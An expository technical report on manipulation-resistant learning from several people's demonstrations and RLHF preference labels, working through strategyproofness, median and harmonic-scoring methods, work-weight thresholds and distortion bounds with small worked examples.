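The weights suggest why the second person's best choice depends on the partner. The first partner wants a feature that the second person values almost as much as their own favourite, so the second person gains little by pulling the robot away from it. The other partner wants a feature that the second person does not value at all, which gives the second person a reason to exaggerate.

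Of the two results, the finding that honesty is not always best has stronger support. An approximate solver can establish it by finding a single lie that benefits the person telling it, but when the solver returns the honest trajectory, it may have missed such a lie. The experiment covers one small grid, and its simulated people know both the robot's algorithm and their partner's demonstration, which real people would rarely know.

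### When people only report what they prefer

The clearest modern example of β = 0 is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a common way of training language models. Labellers compare pairs of outputs, the developer fits a reward function to their choices, and the model learns to produce high-reward outputs. A labeller who says the worse output is better loses nothing except through the effect on the model.

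*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies *k* labellers who each compare *n* fixed pairs. Each labeller's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and labellers make mistakes according to the noisy-choice formula. A strategic labeller answers as if they had different weights. A method is *strategyproof* if answering according to one's true weights is a dominant strategy.

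Their simplest example has two labellers and two options. Option A has half a unit of each of two features, and option B has three quarters of a unit of the first feature only. The first labeller gives the first feature a weight of 1 and the second feature a weight of 0, and the second labeller does the reverse. Option A has a total reward of 1 and option B has 0.75, so the method should choose A. If the first labeller pretends to dislike the second feature by reporting a weight of −1 for it, A's apparent total falls to 0.5 and the method chooses B. The first labeller's reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second's falls from 0.5 to 0. They construct a similar example for a method that aims to help whoever is worst off, so changing the definition of social welfare does not solve the problem.

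One strategic labeller can do much more damage than this. Suppose four labellers each put a weight of 0.25 on feature 1, and a fifth puts a weight of 1 on feature 2. Option A has almost one unit of feature 1. Option B has 0.01 units of feature 2 and slightly more of feature 3 than A has of feature 1. Nobody cares about feature 3, so A is better by a wide margin. But if the fifth labeller claims to care only about feature 3, with a weight of 1, B narrowly wins. That labeller gains 0.01, and the others together lose almost 1. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove in this way that a single labeller can make the result almost arbitrarily bad.

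The example works only because the fifth labeller can claim a much larger stake than anyone else. If every labeller's weights had to have a length of 1, the other four would give option A a score of almost 4, and one person could not overturn it. But as Cara and Dan showed, putting everyone on the same scale does not remove the incentive to exaggerate.

### The price of making lies useless

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible social welfare, so its distortion is at least *k*. They prove this by turning elections into RLHF problems and applying Gibbard's theorems.

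Suppose five labellers each have a different favourite worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the others, and there is a compromise worth 0.99 to everybody, for a total reward of 4.95. A method that follows one labeller gets a total of about 1. A method restricted to two options will almost certainly miss the compromise if it could have been any of many options. Since every strategyproof method is a mixture of these, none can do much better than 1, or about a fifth of the compromise's total. With a hundred labellers, the figure falls to about 1 per cent.

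Drawing a labeller at random and choosing their favourite always reaches this limit, provided no reward is negative. Each labeller gets their favourite with probability at least 1/k, and no compromise could give them a higher reward than their favourite. So in the worst case, no strategyproof method does better than this one, the simplest of Gibbard's unattractive systems. We can infer little about typical cases from this result, however. If all the labellers have the same favourite, following any one of them is ideal.

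To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem. They assume that the policy can set the average amount of each feature anywhere within its range, whatever the amounts of the others. They then replace the average of people's weights with the median:

1. Estimate each labeller's weights from their answers, along with a range of weights that fit the answers reasonably well.
2. For each feature, take the median weight across labellers, for every combination of weights within those ranges.
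3. Choose the policy whose reward is highest under the least favourable of these medians.

They call this the *Pessimistic Median of MLEs*, after the maximum-likelihood estimates in the first step. Suppose three people put weights of 2, −1 and −2 on a feature, and the method estimates these weights without error. The median is −1, so the policy keeps the feature as low as possible. The first person would like more of it, but claiming a weight of 100 leaves the median at −1. With an average, the same claim would have reversed the decision. Because the features do not constrain each other, only the sign of each median matters, and the method amounts to a majority vote on each feature, like the housemates' vote on the wall and the door.

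When features compete, the median stops protecting against lies. In a garden, a bed of flowers takes space from vegetables. Suppose the robot can plant only one of the two and picks whichever has the higher median weight:

| | Vegetables | Flowers |
|---|---|---|
| First person | 6 | 5 |
| Second person | 4 | 10 |
| Third person | 2 | 2 |
| Median | 4 | 5 |

The robot plants flowers, which are worth 17 in total. If the first person claims that flowers are worth 0, the median for flowers drops to 2 and the robot plants vegetables. The first person gets 6 instead of 5, while the total falls to 12.

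Even with independent features, the guarantee is only approximate, because the method has to estimate the weights from noisy answers and a false report can exploit the errors. With high probability, the most a labeller can gain by lying is proportional to

κ √((d + log(k/δ)) / n),

where *d* is the number of features, δ is the probability that the guarantee fails, and κ measures how poorly the labeller's comparisons cover the policies that the method might choose. Four times as many comparisons halve this limit. In most work on learning from fixed data, the comparisons only need to cover the best policy well. Here they have to cover every policy, because a lie could lead the method to any of them.

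Kleine Buening and colleagues also bound how much social welfare the method loses. Ignoring logarithms, one term of the bound shrinks like √(d/k) and another grows like k√(d/n), where k is the number of labellers and n is the number of comparisons each one makes. Adding labellers reduces the first term, but each time their number doubles, each labeller must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second term from growing.

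The first term comes from treating the median as an estimate of the average that improves as more people take part. This is reasonable if preferences are spread evenly around the average, but not if a minority cares much more than the rest. If 30 per cent of people give a feature a weight of 10 and the others give it −1, the average is 2.3, so more of the feature would raise social welfare. But the median is −1 however many people the developer asks, and the bound on lost welfare does not hold for such a group. The method still protects against lying, because it ignores how strongly people feel.

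*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) makes a related point about ordinary RLHF. If labellers always give the same answer to the same question, they can lie about which output they prefer but not about how strongly. In that limit, RLHF becomes *voting by issues*, a separate vote on each question, which is strategyproof. Labellers who sometimes make mistakes can manipulate the result in another way, by changing how often they give each answer, as Dan did when he picked his favourite option 98.7 per cent of the time.

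The paper also bounds how far the result of RLHF with honest but noisy labellers can be from the voting result. In this report's notation, each labeller's contribution to the bound is proportional to exp(−λm), where *m* is the strength of their weakest preference on any question the system will face. With λ = 5, that factor is 0.007 if *m* is 1, but 0.61 if *m* is 0.1. The two methods therefore nearly agree when everyone has a clear preference on every question, and may differ considerably when some people are almost indifferent. Voting by issues ignores the variation in people's answers that shows how much they care, because that variation also lets them exaggerate. The robot therefore lacks the information it would need to choose a compromise like Cara and Dan's.

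## How much the work must pay for honest demonstrations

In the shared garden, Ana works honestly once the work weight β exceeds 1.5. That threshold depends on how the robot would respond to each kind of Saturday, but a cruder condition holds for any robot.

Call a trajectory *best* if no other gives the person a higher direct return. Let Δ be the gap between the best return and the next highest. Let G be the difference between the highest and lowest returns that the robot's behaviour could give the person. Suppose that τ* is a best trajectory and τ is not. By demonstrating τ instead of τ*, the person gives up at least βΔ, because

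β(R(τ*) − R(τ)) ≥ βΔ.

The robot's response can make up for at most G of this loss, because

E[R(g(τ, τ₋ᵢ))] − E[R(g(τ*, τ₋ᵢ))] ≤ G.

If βΔ > G, then τ is worse for the person than τ*, whatever the others do. The person will therefore demonstrate only best trajectories. If there is only one best trajectory, demonstrating it is a dominant strategy. This is true whether the robot follows the majority, obeys one person or does the opposite of what people show it.

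Gibbard's theorems do not rule this out, because they apply only when people may rank the possible outcomes in any order. Here each person's outcome includes their own work as well as the robot's behaviour, and a large β means that everyone ranks outcomes mainly by their own work. Requiring a large β therefore also restricts preferences, but it limits only how much people care about the robot and still lets them like any tasks.

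In December, Fickinger and colleagues compared this to *partial verification*, a model from economics in which a system catches any lie that is too far from the truth. With real work, nobody has to catch lies. What a person loses by lying rises gradually with the damage to their own results, so they lose little from a lie that hardly affects those results.

Fickinger and colleagues give the real-world example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. In less than a day, pranksters taught it to make racist comments. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where such comments have consequences for the poster. But those consequences depend on what people post, so they would also stop someone from showing an honest but unpopular preference. The cost βΔ, by contrast, falls only on people who act against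 their own preferences.

No smaller β would protect against every robot. Someone could build a robot that gives Ana its best season only if she demonstrates her second-favourite kind of Saturday, and its worst season otherwise. She would gain G by pretending and lose βΔ. With most robots that anyone would want to build, she would gain much less by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues call a method *ε-strategyproof* if nobody can raise their expected reward by more than ε by lying. For such a method, ε can replace G, so people are honest if they would lose more than ε in their own work by lying, that is, if βΔ > ε.

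### The published bounds for a single choice

The December paper claims that every mechanism is straightforward when β is large enough. Proposition 2 requires β > M when rewards are whole numbers between 0 and M. Proposition 3 requires β > M/γ for other rewards up to M. Here γ is the smallest difference, across people, between a person's highest reward and their next highest, not the discount factor.

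Fickinger and colleagues give no proofs, but both bounds follow from βΔ > G when each person makes a single choice from the same options and has one favourite. If the rewards are whole numbers, Δ is at least 1. G cannot exceed M, so β > M is enough. For other rewards, Δ is at least γ, so β > M/γ gives βΔ > M ≥ G.

Because γ is the smallest gap in the group, one undecided person raises the bound on β for everyone. With M = 1 and a gap of 0.05, β must exceed 20, so people must give their own work more than 95 per cent of the total weight. With a gap of 0.01, β must exceed 100.

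### A plurality vote between three cooks

These bounds allow for the worst possible robot. To see how large β must be for a more ordinary one, suppose that three housemates each cook their own dinner while a robot watches. The robot then cooks one dinner for all of them, choosing the dish that the most housemates cooked and breaking ties at random. This rule is called *plurality voting*. Finn values soup at 0.5, curry at 0.45 and pasta at 0.05.

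If the other two cook the same dish, the robot makes that dish whatever Finn does. If they cook different dishes and one of them cooks soup, Finn gets his favourite by cooking soup as well. He has a reason to lie only when one of them cooks curry and the other cooks pasta:

| Finn cooks | Value of his own dinner | Robot makes | Value of the robot's dinner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup | 0.5β | Any of the three, at random | 0.333 |
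| Curry | 0.45β | Curry | 0.45 |

Cooking curry costs him 0.05β and gains him 0.117, so it pays if β is below 2.33. For someone with rewards a, b and c in descending order that add up to 1, lying can pay if

(1 + β)b > βa + 1/3.

If a is greater than b, this is the same as β < (b − 1/3)/(a − b). The threshold depends heavily on how close the top two options are:

| Rewards | Honest under plurality if β exceeds | G/Δ | M/γ, with M = 1 |
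|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | (always honest) | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.33 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.5, 0.45, 0.05 | 2.33 | 9 | 20 |
| 0.5, 0.49, 0.01 | 15.7 | 49 | 100 |

The general bounds are several times too high for this robot, partly because they use the whole range of its possible behaviour. Under plurality voting, a lie can only turn a three-way tie into a win for the second choice, which is never worth more than 1/6.

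Fickinger and colleagues also asked what share of all possible rewards makes a person willing to lie in this vote. In Proposition 4 they report that the share is 1/3 when β = 0 and 1/9 when β = 1. The inequality above gives a formula for every β, which does not appear in their papers:

share = 1 / (3(1 + 2β)).

To derive it, picture all the rewards with a ≥ b ≥ c as a triangle with corners at (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The people who might lie fill a smaller triangle inside it. The two triangles share the corners (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The smaller triangle's remaining corner is on the side where c = 0. Putting b = 1 − a into the equation (1 + β)b = βa + 1/3 gives

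a = (2/3 + β) / (1 + 2β).

This point is 1/(3(1 + 2β)) of the way from (1/2, 1/2, 0) to (1, 0, 0). The triangles have the same height, so the smaller one's area is the same fraction of the larger one's. By symmetry, the result is the same for the other orders of preference.

| β | Share who might lie |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% |
| 1 | 11.1% |
| 5 | 3.0% |
| 20 | 0.8% |

The formula confirms both December figures but contradicts Theorem 8 of the July paper, in which Fickinger and colleagues give 1/9 as the share of people who might lie at β = 0 but not at β = 1. That share should be 1/3 − 1/9 = 2/9. The 1/9 seems to be the share who might still lie at β = 1.

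No finite β brings the share to zero, because some people will always find two options almost equally good. They lose very little by lying, but their lies can have a large effect on others. If Finn's lie gets everyone curry, the housemate who cooked pasta loses any chance of a pasta dinner from the robot.

The share also counts everyone who would lie in *some* situation, so it overstates how often people lie. If all three housemates' rewards are random and the other two cook their favourites, those two will split between Finn's second and third choices in only two cases out of nine. A randomly chosen person could therefore profit from a lie about 2.5 per cent of the time at β = 1, compared with 7.4 per cent at β = 0.

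Finn also has to foresee the opportunity. If he treats all nine combinations of the others' dishes as equally likely, he should cook soup even at β = 0. Whichever dish he cooks, the robot then has a 63 per cent chance of making that dish and an 18.5 per cent chance of making each of the other two. Longtime housemates can guess better than that, and so can people who work one after another and see what the others did.

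A very small β can change how a group behaves. At β = 0, all three housemates could keep cooking a dish they all dislike, since no one can change the robot's choice alone. *A Local-Dominance Theory of Voting Equilibria* (2014) discusses *truth-biased* voters, who get a negligible bonus for voting for their true favourite. This removes many unreasonable equilibria, including those in which everyone votes for the candidate they like least. The bonus matters only to people whose vote would not affect the result. Finn's choice of curry affects the result, so a negligible bonus would not stop him.

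### People with two favourites

Suppose Hugo values soup and curry at 1 each and pasta at 0. If his housemates cook curry and pasta, he should cook curry, which gives him a curry dinner from the robot instead of a one-in-three chance of pasta. If they cook soup and pasta, he should cook soup. The dinner he cooks himself is worth 1 either way, so he has no dominant strategy at any β.

His rewards are whole numbers with M = 1, so Proposition 2 would give him a dominant strategy for every β above 1. Proposition 2 is therefore false as stated, and so is Proposition 3. Above these bounds, people making a single choice still demonstrate only their favourites. Hugo never cooks pasta, and he always cooks one of the dishes he likes best. A robot can safely conclude that he likes that dish at least as much as the others, but not that it is his only favourite.

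### Longer tasks

Both propositions also have a problem when a demonstration has several steps, because the December paper defines M as a limit on the reward for a single state and action, while a person cares about the total reward across all the steps.

Suppose that three couriers each drive one of three routes, and a robot van then takes the route that most of them drove, again choosing at random if there is a tie. Each route has ten streets. Gita gets a reward of 1 for every street she likes and 0 for every other street. She likes all ten streets on the north route, nine on the central route and none on the south route. Since M is 1, Proposition 2 would make her honest at β = 2. But if her colleagues drive the central and south routes, her options are:

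| Gita drives | Direct reward, times β | Robot's expected return | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 20 | 6.3 | 26.3 |
| Central | 18 | 9 | 27 |
| South | 0 | 0 | 0 |

She does best by driving the central route. If her colleagues drive the north and south routes instead, she does best by driving north, for a total of 30. She still has no dominant strategy, even though she has no ties between favourites this time.

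Over T steps, G can be as large as T × M, so β > TM is enough for whole-number returns. For Gita, this means β > 10. Alternatively, the bound can stay as printed if M limits the return of the whole trajectory. With this robot, Gita becomes honest once β exceeds 2.67.

Multiplying by T does not repair Proposition 3, because gains and losses at different steps can nearly cancel. Suppose that the routes have only two streets each, with these rewards:

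| Route | First street | Second street | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Central | 0.65 | 0.64 | 1.29 |
| South | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The highest reward for any street is 1 and the next highest is 0.65, so γ = 0.35. The printed bound is about 2.9, and doubling it for two steps gives 5.7. But the relevant gap is between whole trajectories, not single steps, and Gita loses only 0.01β by driving the central route. If her colleagues drive the central and south routes, the central route gains her about 0.43, so she will mislead the robot unless β exceeds about 43.

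Chance can also shrink the gap, even when every reward is a whole number. If another route matches the best one except for a 1 per cent risk of missing a street worth 1, its expected return is only 0.01 lower.

In many long tasks, a person can change one small step and leave the rest of the work as it was. If the robot reacts strongly to that step, the person can mislead it while giving up little, and may gain a lot. Whether a robot is safer watching a month of work than a day therefore depends on how much of the month a person would have to spoil to change what the robot learns.

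### Doing the same work many times

In July, Fickinger and colleagues studied a case in which each person makes the same kind of choice T times before the robot makes a single choice of its own. They define a person's *truthfulness* as the share of these rounds in which the person picks a favourite. Let R* be the person's highest reward, Δ* the gap to the next highest, and *q* a required level of truthfulness. Their Theorem 7 states that if

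T > R* / ((1 − q)Δ*),

then any strategy with truthfulness below *q* is strictly worse than complete honesty, whatever the others do.

The reasoning is similar to that for the general condition. Someone whose truthfulness is below *q* picks an inferior option in more than (1 − q)T rounds and loses at least Δ* each time. The robot's one choice can make up for at most R* of that loss. If Cara's rewards are 0.6, 0.4 and 0 and the required truthfulness is 0.9, then R* = 0.6 and Δ* = 0.2, so T must exceed 0.6/(0.1 × 0.2) = 30. If Cara works more than 30 rounds herself, she has no reason to pick an inferior option in more than a tenth of them.

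Whether Cara still has a reason to do so in a few rounds depends on how the robot interprets her choices. Fickinger and colleagues propose that the robot count each person's most frequent choice as one vote and pick the option with the most votes. To change her vote, Cara would have to pick another option in at least half of her rounds. Under this rule, people are honest if T > 2C/ε (their Corollary 1), where T is the number of rounds, C is an upper limit on the rewards, and ε is a lower limit on the gap between the best and next-best rewards. Seven rounds are enough for Cara, because changing her vote would take at least four of them and lose her 0.8 in reward, more than the robot's choice could be worth to her.

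Counting everyone's choices together would be much less safe than giving each person one vote. Suppose the housemates each cook T dinners before the robot cooks one, and every dinner counts equally. One of Finn's housemates always cooks curry and the other always cooks pasta. If the robot adds up all the dinners and Finn always cooks soup, the three dishes tie. Finn can break the tie by cooking curry once. He loses 0.05 by doing so and gains 0.117, however large T is. If each person has one vote, he has to cook curry for more than half of his dinners to break the tie. With five dinners, he would lose 0.15 by cooking three curries, which is more than he would gain, so he cooks soup every time.

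The earlier formula gives the share of people who might lie under the one-vote rule. When the number of rounds, T, is odd, a lie takes (T + 1)/2 rounds, and substituting this number for β gives a share of 1/(3(T + 2)), which is 1/9 for one round and about 1 per cent for 31. These figures assume that the robot acts only once. If it went on to cook 100 dinners, Finn would have to cook more than 460 of his own before honesty was his best choice.

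Theorem 7 also needs an assumption that the July paper does not make. In that paper, people receive a reward in every round, including those in which someone else chooses, and they can respond to what others did earlier. Suppose Cara and Dan take turns. Dan's rewards for the three options are 0, 0.4 and 0.6, and he picks the second option if Cara has just picked it and the third otherwise. Over one turn each, Cara gets 0.6 from her own turn and nothing from Dan's if she always picks her favourite, but 0.4 from each turn, or 0.8 in total, if she always picks the second option.

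Over 31 turns each, Cara's compromise earns her 6.2 more than honesty, far more than the robot's final choice could be worth. Her strategy has a truthfulness of zero, yet its advantage over honesty grows as rounds are added. The theorem does hold if people care only about their own rounds and the robot's choice, as in the objective with β, or if they cannot respond to one another. The compromise also makes Dan better off, so a strategy that counts as untruthful here may be good for everyone.

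### Work that can vary by any amount

Some work has no smallest gap Δ, because a person can always depart from it a little less. Two people share a robot that averages the number of flower beds they water. One waters 2, and the other wants 6. Suppose that the second person's loss is the square of the distance from 6, both for their own work and for the robot's, and that they can water part of a bed. Their best demonstration is then

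6 + 1/(β + 0.25).

At β = 0 this is 10, the same exaggeration as before. It falls to 6.8 at β = 1, 6.1 at β = 10 and 6.01 at β = 100. The person always exaggerates, but as β grows the exaggeration soon becomes too small to matter. If they can water only whole beds, they water exactly 6 once β exceeds 1.75.

The result is different if the loss is the distance from 6. Each extra bed then lowers the person's reward by β and moves the average of two people by half a bed. They are honest once β exceeds 0.5, even if they can water part of a bed. In a group of N people, one extra bed moves the average by only 1/N, so β needs to exceed only 1/N, or 0.1 for ten people. A smaller β is therefore enough when each person has little influence on the robot, although many people deviating in the same direction could still change its behavior substantially.

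### The gridworld experiment

The December paper also tested β in a simulation. Fickinger and colleagues extended their solver for misleading demonstrations so that it maximises

β × (direct return) − ‖φ(τ) − target‖².

The target is the set of feature counts that would bring the robot's average to the person's own ideal. One of two simulated people always behaved honestly, and the solver chose the demonstration of the other, who was strategic. When β was above 100, the strategic person became honest too, and the robot's behaviour produced significantly higher social welfare.

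The experiment supports the idea that people mislead the robot less when their own work matters more, and that others benefit as a result. But the threshold of 100 is a poor guide to how large β has to be elsewhere, because the solver's second term is a squared distance and not a reward. Suppose the features were hours spent in different places. Measuring them in half-hours would double all the counts. The direct return would double too, but the squared distance would be four times as large, so the threshold would rise from 100 to 200 with no change in the task. In the objective that the propositions use, β compares one return with another, so both would double and the threshold would stay the same.

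### When careful work misleads the robot

In all these results, honest work means choosing a favourite every time. But the robot that found Cara and Dan's compromise relied on their mistakes, and Dan misled it by making fewer.

Dan's work does not discourage him from exaggerating, since his usual choices earn him an average of 0.53 and the exaggerated ones earn him 0.59. If he can avoid mistakes by being more careful, a higher β gives him more reason to be careful. He is not lying by the standard of the propositions. The robot goes wrong because it takes his care as a sign that the second option is worth nothing to him.

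To avoid this error, the robot has to allow for people who choose perfectly when enough is at stake. It can then trust that Cara likes the first option best and Dan the third, but their choices no longer show that both would be fairly happy with the second.

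## Arranging the work so that people reveal a full ranking

If Cara and Dan always pick their favourites, the robot learns nothing about the second option, which has the highest total reward. A large enough β makes people honest about their favourites but gives them no reason to show what they think of anything else. To find a compromise, the robot has to get them to do some other work as well.

Fickinger and colleagues propose a way to get a full ranking in both of their 2020 papers. People choose the work, but the robot decides whether to carry it out, and it carries out each option only once per person. To earn anything more, someone who has already had their favourite must move on to their second choice, and then their third. The order in which they do the work gives the robot their ranking.

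### Algorithm 1

The December paper sets out the procedure as Algorithm 1. With *m* options, it runs for up to *m* rounds:

1. In round *t*, each person in turn picks an option.
2. If the option is new for that person, the robot executes it and adds 1/t to the option's score. If the person has picked it before, nothing happens.
3. At the end of the round, the robot stops with probability 1 − 2^(−1/m) and chooses one of the *m* options completely at random.
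4. If the robot gets through all *m* rounds without stopping, it chooses an option at random, with probabilities proportional to the scores.

The robot continues after each round with probability 2^(−1/m), so it gets through all *m* rounds with probability 1/2. With three options, it stops after any given round with a probability of about 21 per cent. (The July paper gives the probability of a random choice as 2^(−1/m), apparently by mistake. With three options, the robot would then reach the final lottery less than 1 per cent of the time.)

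Fickinger and colleagues assume that people value early rewards more than later ones, which gives them a reason to do their favourite work first. The risk that the work will end early has the same effect, since a person who saves their favourite for last may never get to do it.

Suppose Cara and Dan, with rewards of 0.6, 0.4, 0 and 0, 0.4, 0.6, work through the options from best to worst:

| Round | Cara picks | Dan picks | Points for each pick |
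|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | Third | 1 |
| 2 | Second | Second | 1/2 |
| 3 | Third | First | 1/3 |

The first and third options each score 4/3 and the second scores 1, for a total of 11/3. Their probabilities in the final lottery are therefore 4/11, 3/11 and 4/11 in order. The average total reward is 0.655 with the final lottery and 0.667 with an early stop, which gives an overall average of 0.66. The second option gives 0.8, but the robot chooses it about 30 per cent of the time.

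This result is slightly worse than a robot would get by ignoring Cara and Dan and choosing at random. The scoring rule gives more to an option that one person ranks first and the other ranks last than to an option that both rank second. But the same rankings also fit the all-or-nothing rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 1. With those rewards, the algorithm averages 0.70 out of a possible 1, compared with 0.67 for a random choice. Because the rankings are the same in both cases, the algorithm compromises between them.

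### Why an honest ranking is best

The July paper claims that the algorithm gives people an incentive to reveal their true rankings. This is correct if people can pick only from the options they have not yet used. Each person then hands out 1, 1/2 and 1/3 points, so the total is always 11/3. Cara can only decide which option gets which score, and she does best by giving the highest score to the option she values most. The final lottery is worth 0.327 to her if she ranks the options honestly, but 0.3 if she swaps her first two choices.

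In the final lottery, the robot in effect draws one person at random and then takes that person's first, second or third choice with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11. Nobody else affects the result after the draw, so the lottery is a mixture of unilateral systems, one of the types that Gibbard's 1978 theorem allows. An early stop ignores everyone's choices, so it does not affect the incentives.

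The argument does not depend on β, so honest ranking is best even if people care only about the robot's final choice. They could instead write their rankings on slips of paper, and the robot could run the same lottery without making anyone do work they dislike. With three options, the work under Algorithm 1 lasts an average of 2.4 rounds. Cara earns about 0.92 from her own work in that time, whereas doing her favourite in every round would earn her 1.45. With 100 options, each person would do an average of 72 different pieces of work.

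Real work gives people a stronger reason to rank carefully than ranking on paper does. If Cara swaps her second and third choices on paper, she loses about 0.009 in a group of two and 0.0002 in a group of 100, because her slip has less influence in a larger group. If she has to do the work in that order, she also loses 0.065β in a group of any size, because the robot may stop before she gets to her second choice.

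All of this assumes that people do not react to one another's choices. Suppose Dan puts the second option at the top of his ranking whenever he sees Cara do so, and then ranks the third above the first. If Cara puts the second option at the top, the final lottery is worth 0.355 to her, more than she gets from an honest ranking. The robot could prevent this by hiding people's choices from one another, which is easy with slips of paper but harder when they share a garden.

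### Repeating an old choice

The printed algorithm does not limit people to their remaining options. Someone who repeats an earlier choice gets no reward for that round but avoids giving points to an option they dislike. The following check, which is not in either paper, shows that repeating a choice can leave someone better off.

Suppose Cara picks the first option, then the second, and then the first again. Dan ranks honestly. The third option loses the 1/3 point that Cara would have given it:

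| Option | Score if Cara ranks all three | Score if Cara repeats | Probability if Cara repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4/3 | 4/3 | 0.4 |
| Second | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Third | 4/3 | 1 | 0.3 |

The final lottery is now worth 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.36 to Cara, up from 0.327. The robot reaches this lottery only half the time, so her overall gain is about 0.016.

A larger β does not remove this incentive, because the work Cara skips is worth nothing to her. If her rewards were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, skipping the third option would lose her 0.1β, and she would skip it only if β were below about 0.19. The collegial approach relies on people losing something when they mislead the robot, so it gives no protection when the work they skip is worth nothing to them.

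In general, leaving out an option improves the final lottery for a person if that option is worth less to them than the lottery's average. This average depends on what other people do. When Dan ranks honestly, Cara should still include the second option. If his ranking were the same as hers, the average would be higher, and at β = 0 she would do best to pick only the first option. She therefore has no dominant strategy at β = 0, and the printed mechanism is not straightforward.

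If Cara and Dan both skip their last choice, all three options score 1 and the lottery is worth 0.333 to each of them, slightly more than if both had ranked honestly. The loophole does no harm in this example, but with many options, people may skip much of the list, and the robot will not learn how they rank the options they skipped.

The robot can fix this by accepting only options that the person has not yet picked. If someone repeats a choice, the robot can draw one of their remaining options at random and give it the points for that round. The person then hands out the same total number of points as everyone else, and a random order can't be better for them than their true one. In the last round, each person has only one option left, so the robot can add its points without making anyone do the work.

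### The guarantee and where it comes from

Fickinger and colleagues claim that the algorithm's distortion is at most of order √(m log m). Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best possible total reward to the robot's expected total reward. For Cara and Dan's actual rewards, the ratio is 0.8/0.66, or about 1.2. The bound holds for every set of rewards and any number of people.

It comes from a voting rule in Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues (2015), *Optimal social choice functions*. Under *harmonic scoring*, each voter gives 1 point to their first choice, 1/2 to their second, 1/3 to their third, and so on. Half the time, the rule chooses an option with probability proportional to its total score. Otherwise, it chooses uniformly at random. If people rank honestly, Algorithm 1 produces the same probabilities.

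The proof needs each person's rewards to add up to 1, and none can be negative. The July paper states the first condition, but the section of the December paper that gives the bound does not. Let H be the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which grows like the logarithm of *m*, and let N be the number of people. There are two cases, depending on the score of the best option:

- If its score is at least N√(H/m), the rule chooses it with probability at least 1/(2√(mH)). The expected total reward is therefore at least that fraction of the best possible.
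- If its score is lower, its total reward must also be low. A person who ranks it in place *r* has *r* options worth at least as much as it is, and since all their rewards add up to 1, it can be worth at most 1/r to them. Its total reward is therefore at most its score, which is less than N√(H/m). The completely random choice gives each person an average of 1/m and happens half the time, so the rule achieves at least N/(2m).

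In both cases, the ratio is at most 2√(mH). For 100 options this is about 46, compared with 100 for a rule that always chooses at random. The bound is lower than the random rule's only when there are at least 13 options, so with fewer it doesn't show that watching people helps.

The algorithm can still lose a lot of reward when everybody agrees on a compromise. Suppose 99 people rank 100 options and all rank the same option third, while their first and second choices are spread evenly over the others. Each person values their top three at 1/3 and everything else at 0. The compromise has a total reward of 33, and no other option has more than 0.67. The compromise has by far the highest score, but the lottery chooses it less than 4 per cent of the time, so the expected total is only about 1.9. A robot that always chose the option with the highest score would get all 33, but people would then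 have a reason to lie about their rankings.

### The price of honesty in a ranking

Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues (2022) report in *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* that every strategyproof rule based on rankings has a distortion of at least order √(m log m), a result from *Truthful and Near-Optimal Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization in Multi-Winner Elections* by Bhaskar, Dani and Ghosh (2018). Harmonic scoring is strategyproof, so no other strategyproof rule based on rankings can improve on its guarantee by more than a constant factor.

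Without the requirement of honesty, a rule can do slightly better. The *stable lottery rule* of Ebadian and colleagues has a distortion of at most 2√m, or 20 for 100 options. It randomly draws a committee of about √m options so that, on average, few people prefer any single option to every option on the committee. It then picks a winner at random, half the time from the committee and half the time from all the options. Boutilier and colleagues had already shown that no rule based on rankings can guarantee a distortion below about √m/2. So, in the worst case, requiring honesty multiplies the distortion by only about √(log m), and most of the loss comes from not knowing how strongly people feel.

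Randomness matters more than honesty here. Any rule that always gives the same result for the same rankings has a distortion of at least order m². *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) notes that *plurality*, the rule the robot used for the three cooks, is about as good as such a rule can be. The plurality winner may be the favourite of only one person in *m* and worth only 1/m even to those people, while another option is the second choice of nearly everyone else and worth almost 1/2 to each of them.

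These guarantees also depend on how one puts people's rewards on a common scale:

- If everyone's favourite is worth 1, whatever the others are worth, the best strategyproof rule has a distortion of order m^(2/3). Harmonic scoring is worse than that by a factor of only about (log m)^(1/3).
- If there is no common scale, every rule has a distortion of at least order *m*, and choosing at random is already as good as any other rule up to a constant factor. One person may care far more than everyone else, and a ranking cannot show it.
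- If people's losses are distances, as with the office thermostat, the number of options no longer matters. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (2026) gives a randomised rule with a distortion of at most 2.1248, close to the known lower limit of 2.11264.

The last figure does not come with a guarantee of honesty, and many kinds of work do not fit the distance model.

### Using noise instead of rankings

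The loss of order √m comes from using rankings alone. Choices can carry more information if they vary with the strength of people's preferences. For example, suppose Cara and Dan each pick an option with probability equal to its reward. Cara picks the first option 60 per cent of the time and the second 40 per cent, while Dan picks the third 60 per cent of the time and the second 40 per cent. Together, they pick the second option 40 per cent of the time and each of the others 30 per cent, so we can find the compromise by counting their choices.

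People who follow the noisy-choice formula do not choose in exact proportion to their rewards, but their mistakes still help. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study a large population in which each person compares pairs of options according to this formula. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 and need not add up to anything in particular. If each person makes only one comparison, the system cannot work out anyone's individual rewards, and every method has a distortion of at least

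(λ/2) · (1 + e^(−λ)) / (1 − e^(−λ))

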